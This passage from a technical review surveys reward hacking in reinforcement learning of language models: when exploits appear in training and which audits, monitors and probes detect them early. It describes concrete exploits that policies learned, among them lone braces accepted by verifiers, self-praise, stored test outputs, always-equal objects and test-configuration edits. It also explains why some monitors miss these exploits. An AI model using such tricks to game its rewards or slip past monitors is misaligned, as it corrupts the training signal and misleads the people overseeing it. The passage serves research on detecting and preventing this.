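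The number of rollouts per step varies even more. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 rollouts per iteration, and Lyu and colleagues generated 256 per step. An onset at iteration 450 in the first setup therefore comes after 3.7 million rollouts, and an onset at step 50 in the second comes after 12,800. A ninefold difference in step number is then a nearly 290-fold difference in rollouts.

Training software also differs in what it counts as a step. *DAPO* splits each sampling round into 16 updates, so counting updates gives a number 16 times as high as counting rounds. Mule and colleagues' forecasting model dropped its reasoning near step 24,000, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing the size of a step.

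The learning rate determines how far each update moves the policy. Lyu and colleagues used 0.000001, while Deng and colleagues used 0.00007 by default. These rates are not directly comparable because Deng and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and usually needs a higher rate.

It would help to have a measure that works across runs, and Lyu and colleagues offer a candidate, which they call exposure. It is the number of accepted exploits that the starting policy should produce per step:

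x = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the exploit × share of those that the verifier accepts

They fitted the onset step t to the first exploits in twelve runs and found

t ≈ 281 × x^(−1.03)

An exploit rewarded 3.3 times per step should therefore cross the threshold at about step 82. Each exploit in these runs had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its onset, so a few hundred rewarded examples seem to be enough.

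Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. The expected exploit came first in nine of them, and each time its onset fell inside the predicted 90% range. But the ranges were wide (steps 44 to 153 in one case), and in the six runs with only two planted exploits, the onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

All of their runs used 256 rollouts per step, so the fit cannot show whether the number of exploits in a batch matters or only their share. The answer greatly affects the onset predicted for larger batches. Before any planting, exploits were so rare that x would be only 0.028 with 256 rollouts per step, even if the verifier accepted them all, and the formula would put the onset beyond step 11,000. With 8,192 rollouts per step, x would be 0.89 and the onset would fall near step 320.

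Huang and colleagues used batches of that size but planted no exploits, and exploitation began between iterations 200 and 450. This fits the idea that the number of exploits matters. But each rollout has less effect on the average in a larger batch, which is a reason to expect the share of exploits to matter more. The policy, problems and verifier also differed, so the match may be a coincidence.

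### Eight runs with a known bias

CHERRL removes much of this uncertainty by keeping the setup fixed and changing only the exploit. It trains a Qwen3-4B policy with GRPO on either VerInstruct, which contains instructions with checkable constraints, or HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. Both use rubric rewards, so no verifier compares an answer with a reference.

Two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B, read every output. The clean judge scores it against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. The biased judge looks for one planted feature and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The policy's reward is

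reward = clean score + 0.5 × planted feature

The researchers tested four features on each set of tasks, one per run:

- Lexical bias favours particular words, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and the closing phrase "feel free" on HealthBench.
- Tone bias favours good wishes and reassuring closings.
- Self-praise bias favours statements that the response is good or meets every requirement.
- Format bias favours a fixed structure, such as exactly three headed sections.

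An output with a mediocre clean score of 0.5 and the planted feature earns 1.0, as much as a perfect output without it.

The clean score appears in both rewards and cancels out, so the reward gap in this design is exactly half the share of outputs that get the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means the biased judge found the feature in 20% of outputs. The cancellation also makes the onset date robust to errors by the clean judge, whose scores differed from those of two of the researchers by 0.095 on average. Because the gap measures how often the policy uses the feature, an onset can occur before quality has fallen.

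To find the onset, the researchers average the gap and the prevalence over five steps. They then combine gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalence thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each of the 12 combinations gives a candidate onset step. The researchers take the most frequent candidate as the onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and use the earliest and latest candidates as the ends of an interval.

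Prevalence here covers only outputs with a total reward of at least 0.99. An output with the feature needs a clean score of 0.49 to reach that total, compared with 0.99 for an output without it. Exploits therefore make up a larger share of this group than of the whole batch, so the prevalence condition is easier to meet than it looks from the percentages.

Six of the eight runs produced an exploit.

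| Tasks and bias | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct, tone | None | – | – |
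| HealthBench, format | None | – | – |

The latest onset came seven times as late as the earliest, although the policy, algorithm and bonus size were the same. The exploits also differed in how much their onset step depends on the choice of thresholds. On HealthBench, the lexical exploit passed every combination of thresholds within 4 steps, so its onset step barely depends on that choice. The format exploit took 142 steps to do the same, so step 301 marks only the start of a long transition.

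The researchers think the two runs without an exploit had none because the planted behaviour is rare in those tasks. Responses to a formatting exercise rarely end with good wishes, so the policy seldom samples one that earns the bonus. They expect that much longer training might still produce these exploits.

Self-praise appeared late, but the policies that learned it scored below the untrained model on both IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, and HealthBench. On IFBench, the self-praise policy scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for a policy trained without a bias. On HealthBench, it scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model and 47.4 for the policy trained without a bias. The policies that learned the two faster HealthBench exploits scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly above the untrained model.

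### Exploits that accompany good answers

The last column of the onset table gives the odds ratio, which the researchers use to explain when each exploit appears. It is the odds that a successful output, meaning one with a clean score above 0.5, contains the planted feature, divided by the same odds for the other outputs. For example, if 10% of successful outputs and 17% of the others contain self-praise, the odds are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11, and 0.17 / 0.83, or 0.20. The odds ratio is then 0.54, about what the self-praise runs showed. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful outputs.

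Within each set of tasks, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier onset. The researchers suggest that the clean reward reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers, even without the bonus, but works against one that mostly accompanies bad answers, so that exploit needs more exploration to become common. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage measures a similar association, but they used it to explain an exploit's effect on accuracy rather than its timing.

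Six runs are too few to establish that exploits with higher odds ratios appear earlier. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 6% of the time. The two lowest ratios and the two latest onsets also come from self-praise runs. If the policy rarely praised itself at first, that rarity would explain the late onsets just as well. The researchers already use rarity to explain the runs without an exploit.

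They also repeated two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus, and these runs weaken the case further.

| Size of bonus | Format onset | Format odds ratio | Lexical onset | Lexical odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 133 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.87 |

The format runs used VerInstruct, and the lexical runs used HealthBench. The researchers conclude that features with a lower odds ratio took longer to discover at every bonus size. In their data for these two settings, this holds only at a bonus of 0.5. At 0.3 and 1.0, the format exploit had the higher odds ratio but appeared about 190 steps later than the lexical one. When they computed the ratios from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format exploit had the higher ratio at all three sizes. The association with success may still matter among exploits on the same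 tasks, but it does not predict the order in which exploits appear across different tasks.

### Exploits that are hard to write

The format exploit spread more slowly than the others. In the other five runs, the planted behaviour became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of onset. On HealthBench, the lexical exploit grew from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, whereas the format exploit took 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%.

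The researchers suspected that the format was hard for a small model to produce. To test this, they told the untrained Qwen3-4B what each bias favoured and asked it to comply, 300 times per bias. It succeeded in 100% of trials for the lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. *CHERRL* therefore separates discovery, which determines when an exploit appears, from exploitation, which determines how it grows afterwards. Self-praise was slow to appear, but it then spread quickly because it was easy to write.

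The size of the bonus barely affected how fast the format exploit spread. The exploit's prevalence reached 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169 with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and 30% at about step 311 in all three runs. The researchers take this as evidence that the policy's ability to write the format limited the exploit's growth. The same pattern would also appear if the clean judge already favoured structured answers and the bonus added little.

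Judging by these figures, the earlier onset at a bonus of 1.0 seems to result partly from how onset is defined. With a bonus of 1.0, the gap reaches 0.10 when 10% of outputs contain the feature, but with a bonus of 0.3 it takes 33%. If the researchers kept the same thresholds, the onset could move from step 316 to step 262 even if the behaviour spread at the same speed. The lexical exploit did spread faster with a larger bonus, reaching 20% prevalence at step 139 with the smallest bonus and at step 80 with the largest.

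### Simulating the onset of coding exploits

CHERRL has one run per setting, so it cannot show how much the onset varies by chance. To measure this variation, Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs, with over 19 million rollouts and about 9,000 GPU hours. The policies, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, wrote solutions to LeetCode programming problems. The loopholes were in the code that tested the solutions, so these runs do not involve a model-based verifier.

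In most runs, the prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the solution but did not show its code. The policy could write its own version, and the software then gave full reward if that version passed. A smaller set of runs rewarded any program that passed the examples in the prompt. The policy could get that reward by storing the expected outputs, as in one program that returned 580986 when both inputs were 5.

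Deng and colleagues used five real runs to predict the median step at which five others with identical settings reached the halfway mark, and the prediction was off by 23.5% on average. An onset from a single run, like most in the table of reported onsets, should carry at least that much uncertainty.

Their simulator, SimHack, tries to predict the distribution of onsets without training the policy. For each problem, it stores the probability of three outcomes: a correct program, an exploit, or anything else. The starting probabilities come from responses that the real policy writes before training. SimHack then repeats the following steps:

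1. Select the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw the outcomes of the rollouts at random from the stored probabilities.
3. Compute each rollout's advantage from the rewards in its group, as GRPO does.
4. Update the stored probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

The last step contains the learned part of the model. SimHack tracks d, the change since the start in the log-odds of an outcome relative to "anything else". Leaving out a term that smooths successive updates, the new value is

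new d = d + ρ × (a × d + b)

where ρ follows the learning rate. The numbers a and b depend on what the batch contained, and their values come from fitting real runs. The term with a amplifies or weakens a change that has already begun, and b can start a new one. If the batch rewards an exploit on one problem, b can raise the probability of exploits on other problems too, which a separate growth curve for each problem would miss.

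Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict the onset of exploits in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, with 100 simulated runs for each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The rank correlation between predicted and real medians was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for predictions from five real runs. SimHack's correlation was probably higher because the median of 100 simulations is much less noisy than the median of five runs.

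The 11.3% average includes one recipe with an error of exactly zero, which used a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.00007. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9%. The prediction from real runs also had zero error for it. Deng and colleagues assign the last step as the onset if the exploit never reaches half of rollouts, so exploits probably never dominated under this recipe, in either real or simulated training. A learning rate less than half as high may have been enough to keep the exploit below that threshold for the whole run.

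SimHack did less well at predicting early onsets. Its score for the step by which a fifth of runs had reached the halfway mark was only slightly better than the five real runs' score. It also needs reference runs from the same environment, with the same pool of problems and a known exploit to count, so it can't predict an exploit nobody has seen.

### Rollouts per problem and the order of problems

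Exploits appeared earlier in training when each problem had more rollouts. Deng and colleagues compared groups of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts, and they attribute the earlier onset to a larger group being more likely to contain a rare exploit. If 0.1% of rollouts are exploits, a group of 16 has about a 1.6% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 6.2% chance.

Larger groups also strengthen the push towards an exploit through the advantage formula. On a problem the policy cannot solve, a single accepted exploit in a group of G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. Averaging over the group then divides the exploit's weight by G. If p is the exploit's share of rollouts, the expected push towards it is about p × √(G − 1), which roughly doubles from 16 to 64 rollouts. But a step with 64 rollouts per problem also uses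 four times as many rollouts in total. If exploits appeared in half as many steps, they would appear earlier on the training curve but after twice as many rollouts.

Training on easy problems first, as many developers do, led to an earlier onset of exploits in these runs than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where few correct programs compete with the exploit. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits took hold only on hard problems.

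Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to choose four orderings predicted to delay the exploit, and tested them in real training. On average, the exploit became dominant 96.6% later than under four ordinary orderings. Before that point, the share of problems solved without an exploit was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orderings, the rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.79.

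### Why the starting rate does not fix the date

Lyu and colleagues' formula broadly predicts that an exploit will take over sooner if the policy already produces it often. But Deng and colleagues found a policy that started with a higher rate of exploits and took substantially longer to reach the halfway mark. They present this as a correction to Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which emphasises the starting rate.

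Prime Intellect, a company that sells training infrastructure, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest. In each run of 100 steps, a program rather than a language model judged the stories and secretly rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
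| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The words took over in exact order from most to least common, and even the rarest was about to take over when training ended. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity slows an exploit down but does not prevent it. The rarest words took longer than steady growth in their odds would predict. If the odds of "copper" had grown as fast as those of "midnight", it would have needed about 25 steps instead of 45. This fits the version of the growth equation in which the policy learns little from outputs it rarely samples.

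The starting shares of the rarest words are rough estimates. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. Some words also fit the story better than others. The model could easily mention a copper key, but to include "Tuesday" it began to write a different kind of story, with more iron, rivers and swords.

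A second experiment from Prime Intellect supports Deng and colleagues. It used the same prompt and the same rewarded word, "silver", throughout, but varied how the program scored the visible task.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All checks must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
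| Any one check is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The policy should have used the hidden word equally often at the start of every run, yet the training step at which the exploit appeared varied by a factor of two. The exploit spread fastest when the policy had nothing to learn from the visible task, because differences in reward within a group then came almost entirely from the hidden word. Steady progress on the visible task slowed the exploit's spread.

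This result also suggests that the link between exploits and hard problems depends on how the reward is structured. With an accept-or-reject verifier, an exploit earns no extra reward on problems that the policy already solves. Prime Intellect's hidden bonus was added to the task reward, so the exploit increased the total reward even when every response passed the visible checks.

The two positions are compatible because the starting rate predicts the order of onsets when everything else is the same, as in the forest stories, but predicts it much less well when the verifier or the training recipe changes. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the starting rate alone had a rank correlation of −0.51 with the onset step, compared with −0.84 for exposure, which also includes the verifier's acceptance rate.

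Deng and colleagues' second loophole suggests another reason, which is that a single starting rate for "exploits" can combine outputs that become more common during training with outputs that don't. Many of the early programs that passed only the printed examples were ordinary failed attempts. Few stored the expected outputs, but programs that did so eventually dominated.

### A planted word and models that think first

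Whether the policy writes out its reasoning may also affect when exploits appear. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on everyday requests. The thinking version wrote a reasoning trace before replying, and the other replied directly. A model of human preferences supplied the reward without using a reference answer.

As a test, they added a bonus of half that reward's standard deviation to any response containing the word "absolutely". Each step used 512 rollouts, eight for each of 64 requests.

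| Step | Thinking: share with "absolutely" | Non-thinking: share with "absolutely" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 40 | 15% | 3% |
| 70 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | 96% | 95% |

The thinking model found the bonus sooner, even though it initially used the word less often. If the log-odds grew steadily between measurements, the word appeared in half of rollouts at about step 51 in the thinking model and step 80 in the other. The final steep climb was about equally fast in both models, so the thinking model was ahead because its climb began earlier.

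Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that thinking models exploit a hackable reward sooner, but the experiment does not isolate the reason. The two versions were fine-tuned on different data, one with reasoning traces and one without, and could have differed in other ways before the bonus was introduced. The comparison also includes only one training curve per version. A difference of 30 steps is larger than the typical variation between the median onsets that Deng and colleagues measured, but each of those medians came from five runs, and single runs vary more.

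## Which signals give early warning

Exploitation can begin at different points in training even between runs of the same recipe, so engineers need a warning signal rather than a predicted start date. The signal can come from tests of the verifier before training or from the policy's behaviour during the run. Its value depends on how early it appears, how often it appears in healthy runs, which exploits it misses and what resources it requires.

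### Auditing the verifier before training

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* describes an audit that needs no policy. The researchers took 60 requests from the access-rule task and generated explanations of known quality for each. Some cited exactly the right features, some added irrelevant ones, and others cited nothing useful or stated the wrong decision.

They then compared pairs of explanations with different true scores. The selection error is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. In the audit, they also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. The last column of the table shows how far the policy's true score ended below the average of the runs with an exact checker. It gives two values where there were two seeds.

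| Training checker | Selection error | Scores on average | Loss of true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.504 | Too high | 0.16 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.308 | Too low | 0.23 |
| Rewards any sufficient set of features | 0.208 | Too high | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | Too low | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Rewards recall and ignores precision | 0.132 | Too high | 0.18 |
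| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.043 | Too low | 0.05 |
| Treats related features as one | 0.030 | Too high | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Uses a gate with one rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | Too low | 0.00, 0.03 |

A checker that scores only the decision does no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency checker picks the worse explanation in about a fifth of pairs, mostly because it can't detect padding.

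A low selection error predicts little harm. A high one predicts an exploit if the checker scores too high, and weaker learning if it scores too low. The decision-only checker shows why the audit also needs a short pilot run. It had the highest selection error but not the largest loss, because nearly every group of rollouts was unanimous and its errors rarely reached the policy. The researchers combine these quantities in a formula:

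loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

They fitted β at 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. In the first sufficiency run, 82 of 150 steps carried a signal, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or about 0.21, close to the observed 0.20. For the decision-only run it gives 0.08, half the observed loss. (The fit used selection errors from a second audit, on the training tasks, so these figures are approximate.)

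That second audit took place after the original runs, so the formula describes them in hindsight. The language-model judge's selection error of 0.090 fits the lack of harm in its run, but that is also a hindsight match. The later replication was a real test of the formula. Checkers that scored too high again did more harm for a given selection error, but β fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The audit is therefore useful for ranking verifiers by risk, but not for forecasting how much accuracy a run will lose.

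Applying the audit to a verifier that only accepts or rejects exposes another limit. If the verifier accepts correct responses at rate T and wrong ones at rate F, and its verdicts are independent, the selection error between a correct and a wrong response is

(1 − T) × F + ½ × [T × F + (1 − T) × (1 − F)] = (1 − J) / 2

where J = T − F is Youden's index. An overall selection error therefore contains the same information as J and can hide a rare exploit in the same way.

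Suppose a verifier accepts 97% of correct responses, 2% of ordinary mistakes and 63% of responses that contain only an opening brace. Lyu and colleagues measured that last rate for R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The verifier's selection error is 0.025 against ordinary mistakes and 0.33 against braces. If braces make up 1% of the wrong responses in the audit, the overall error is 0.028, which looks harmless. The audit therefore has to report each type of wrong response separately, and its designers have to think of including braces.

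### Attack tests and the verifier that survived

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers against 13 types of deceptive answer, including symbols, gibberish, hidden instructions to the verifier and prefixes such as a claim that the answer is correct. They paired each type with 471 DeepScaleR problems, which required about 6,100 judgments per verifier. One iteration of their training runs used more rollouts than that, at 8,192.

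The table summarises six representative attack types and adds what happened when a policy trained against each verifier.

| Verifier | Mean success of six attacks | Range | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 22% | 11–35% | Exploited on all three datasets |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18% | 5–26% | No exploit seen |
| General-Verifier | 14% | 4–29% | No exploit seen |
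| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.4% | 0–1% | No exploit seen |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.5% | 0–1% | Exploited in the run of Zhao and colleagues |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in the second row, is the untrained version of the verifier above it. It failed the attack test almost as badly, yet no policy exploited it in these runs. The test result may not be a false alarm, since Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find an exploit and warn that stronger ones might.

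The policy's weakness is only a partial explanation, because the same starting policy learned to write a lone brace when it trained against the fine-tuned verifier. A difference in reward is more likely. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, the verifier without fine-tuning accepted a lone brace on only 13% of problems. An exploit that works 13% of the time earns less reward than honest attempts on every problem that the policy solves more often than that.

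The warning was sometimes correct, however. When Lyu and colleagues trained three policies that already produced exploits on hard problems, one of them learned to exploit the untrained verifier. Policy strength may matter more for exploits that take skill. For example, the sufficiency checker clearly harmed Phi-3.5-mini only when the model was stronger at the start of training.

An attack's success rate is most informative when compared with the rate at which the verifier accepts honest attempts on the hardest training problems. The highest success rate of any single attack string matters more than the average across strings, because one working string is enough for the policy to exploit the verifier.

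This attack test made the opposite error with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model passed almost perfectly, but Zhao and colleagues' policy exploited it with openings such as "Thought Process:". The prompt may explain much of the discrepancy. Huang and colleagues describe adding the question to the prompt as an improvement for their trained verifiers, which suggests that the general models' prompt did not include it. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct stops accepting empty outputs on GSM8K when the prompt omits the question. An attack test can pass an exploitable verifier if it does not use the exact prompt planned for training.

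Test results for one size of a model do not necessarily hold for another. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 16.6% of answers consisting of an explanation, while the 14B and 72B versions accepted none.

### Leaks that did not grow

An audit before training can also find the problems on which a verifier will make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) did this for coding rewards, where the verifier is a set of tests rather than a model. The MBPP benchmark has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about 105. The study sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extra ones.

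This share predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, versus 2.1% on the others.

The predicted leaks did little measurable harm overall. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps with either the original tests or the extra ones, with five seeds each. The runs with the original tests earned 8.4 points more training reward, but their held-out pass rate ended only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

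The extra reward still went to many programs with real bugs. The study examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged 47.6% of them genuinely wrong, with a confidence interval of 36% to 61%. The others failed for different reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. For two other small models, the shares judged genuinely wrong were 45.4% and 62.8%.

False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the noise. An alarm triggered by the size of this share would have gone off at step 0 and stopped runs that were still improving, while one triggered by its growth would not have gone off at all. Longer runs of 800 steps with the other two models also showed no growth, although for one of them the test could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points.

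The policy could reuse little from the wrong programs on other problems. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes. A lone brace, by contrast, works on many problems. The small average effect may also hide harm on some problems. In the main model, performance on held-out problems with leaky tests improved 1.6 points less under the original tests, but another model showed the reverse.

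The audit is useful for repairs even if it can't predict harm. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 problems would remove about half of the false positives.

### How many rollouts to rescore

Once training begins, an engineer can periodically send a sample of rollouts to a more trusted checker. If the verifier and the reference disagree on a share d of n rollouts, and their errors roughly cancel at first, the standard error of the reward gap is

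√(d / n)

With 200 rollouts and 5% disagreement, the standard error is √(0.05 / 200), or about 1.6 percentage points. An alarm set at two standard errors would go off by chance in about 2% of audits, giving a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 audits. At three standard errors, the chance of a false alarm in 20 audits falls to about 3%.

The table applies the stricter rule to the hypothetical exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts, doubles its odds every 14 steps and makes up half the batch at step 141. The verifier accepts the exploit 90% of the time, and the reference never does.

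| Rollouts per audit | Standard error | Alarm level | Exploit's share at that level | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 points | 9.5 points | 10.5% | 97 |
| 200 | 1.6 points | 4.7 points | 5.3% | 82 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 2.1 points | 2.4% | 65 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 1.1% | 48 |

Larger samples soon bring diminishing returns. Halving the detectable share takes four times as many rollouts and gains one doubling period, or 14 steps.

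The interval between audits also matters. An engineer with a budget of 20 rescored rollouts per step could check 200 every ten steps or 1,000 every 50. At step 50, the expected gap is 1.0 points, which is below the larger audit's alarm level, so the exploit would probably go undetected until step 100. The smaller audits have about a 90% chance of raising the alarm by step 90. When an exploit spreads exponentially, frequent small audits are often a better use of the same budget.

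Counting only the rollouts that the verifier accepts and the reference rejects also helps. If these make up half of the 5% disagreement, the standard error with 200 rollouts falls to 1.1 points, and the expected alarm moves from step 82 to step 74 without auditing more rollouts. In either case, the engineer should measure the change since the first few audits.

These calculations assume that the reference recognises the exploit, which may get harder as policies improve. In an exploratory test, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* asked two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to judge code by reading it. Given a correct program and a wrongly accepted one from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, they rated the correct one higher 89% and 79% of the time. When the programs came from the two strong models themselves, the rates for both judges fell to between 59% and 64%. The sets of programs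 also differed in other ways, so the strength of the model that wrote them may not be the only cause.

### Reading the rollouts that earned the most

A rare exploit barely changes an average over hundreds of ordinary responses. Sorting the rollouts by advantage makes it easier to find, because the top of the list then holds rollouts that the verifier accepted on problems where it rejected the rest of the group.

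Suppose the hypothetical exploit has reached 1% of rollouts, at about step 47. Over ten steps of 256 rollouts each, it raises the average verifier reward by about half a point. The standard error of that average is a full point, so the increase can't be distinguished from noise on the reward curve.

Suppose the policy can't solve a quarter of the problems, and the verifier accepts 2% of its ordinary mistakes. Those problems produce 640 rollouts in the ten steps. The verifier accepts about 13 ordinary mistakes and 6 exploits among them, so nearly a third of the accepted rollouts are exploits. An engineer who reads ten of these accepted rollouts has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one exploit. Reading ten random rollouts from the whole batch would give only about a 10% chance.

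Reading high-reward responses also works for rubric rewards, where scores are more finely graded and the engineer can start with the highest. But the engineer has to notice that something is wrong, which is easy with a lone brace and harder with a polite closing phrase that looks harmless in any single response.

### An agent that reads the logs

Phrases like that are among the planted exploits in CHERRL, the testbed that gives a bonus for features such as self-praise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses CHERRL to test an agent that looks for exploits in training logs. The agent is a language model with analysis tools. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not to the clean scores or the bonuses.

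It usually begins by comparing early and late responses to find a feature that has become more common. It then counts that feature at several checkpoints to narrow down when it rises, and checks the high-scoring responses from that period. The researchers compared it with a monitor built on the same model, Qwen3.5-plus, which judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing responses across steps.

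| Run | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | Single-response monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 86 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |

The agent found the exploit in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. The format run accounts for 82 of those steps, though its estimate still falls inside the reference interval of 301 to 443. The monitor missed three runs and was off by 217 steps in the other three. When given the total scores, it missed the same three runs and its error rose to 300 steps.

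Comparison over time probably explains much of the difference between the agent and the monitor. "Feel free to ask" is a normal way to end medical advice, and becomes suspicious only when it goes from rare to ending most responses. But the agent also read far more, using about 1.7 million tokens per run against the monitor's 0.1 million. A general coding assistant with the same underlying model and access to the whole log also found all six exploits, with a total error of 198. Access to the log therefore seems to explain the detections, and the specialised procedure seems to explain some of the precision.

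The search has to include checkpoints from the middle of the run. In a development test, an agent built on another model compared only the first and last checkpoints and put the onset at step 631 instead of 116. The agent can also find the right onset but misidentify the exploit. A version built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B placed the onset of the HealthBench self-praise exploit within one step of the reference but labelled it a formatting template. An engineer relying on that label would have fixed the wrong part of the rubric.

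One search cost the researchers about five cents, so repeating it every 50 steps would add almost nothing to the cost of training. It is unclear whether repeated searches would give early warning, because the agent read completed logs, and at step 75 of a live run it would have no later responses to compare. The rate of false alarms is also unknown, because all six runs contained an exploit. The researchers had two CHERRL runs without one but left them out of this test.

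### Asking the policy about the exploit

Beigi and colleagues measured a lead time directly, with coding rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with flawed tests, which a program could pass by returning an object that compares equal to everything, exiting early or changing the test configuration. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the full ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether it would pass the flawed tests and how.

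Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs for which all three answers earned at least 4. It passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the policy's own exploits reached a sustained 25% of rollouts at about step 164. However, Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 level to describe these runs and did not test it as an alarm on new ones.

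The probe also provided information that a simple count of exploits did not. The table shows the average exploit rate 20 steps after checkpoints with different probe scores.

| Exploit rate now | Low probe score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy that could explain exploits but rarely used them was closer to trouble than one that used them often but could not explain them.

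The probe score can stay high after a policy has mostly stopped exploiting flawed tests. When Beigi and colleagues switched an exploiting policy to accurate tests, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. The high score would be a false alarm about current behaviour, but when they restored the flawed tests, the exploit rate reached 25% again in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

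They also looked for the same knowledge in the policy's internal activations and found it a few steps earlier. However, they derived the patterns to look for from the checkpoint at step 200, after the exploits had taken over, so this signal could not have been used live in a first run. The questions have a similar limit, because preparing them requires examples of the exploit and an accurate checker. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for model-based verifiers, where a policy may repeat a string without having learned why it is accepted.

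### Evaluator stress tests

A stress test changes something about a response that should not affect its quality, such as its formatting, and scores the response again. If the score changes a lot, it probably depends on surface features. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025; current version January 2026) proposes this as a general detector of proxy gaming.

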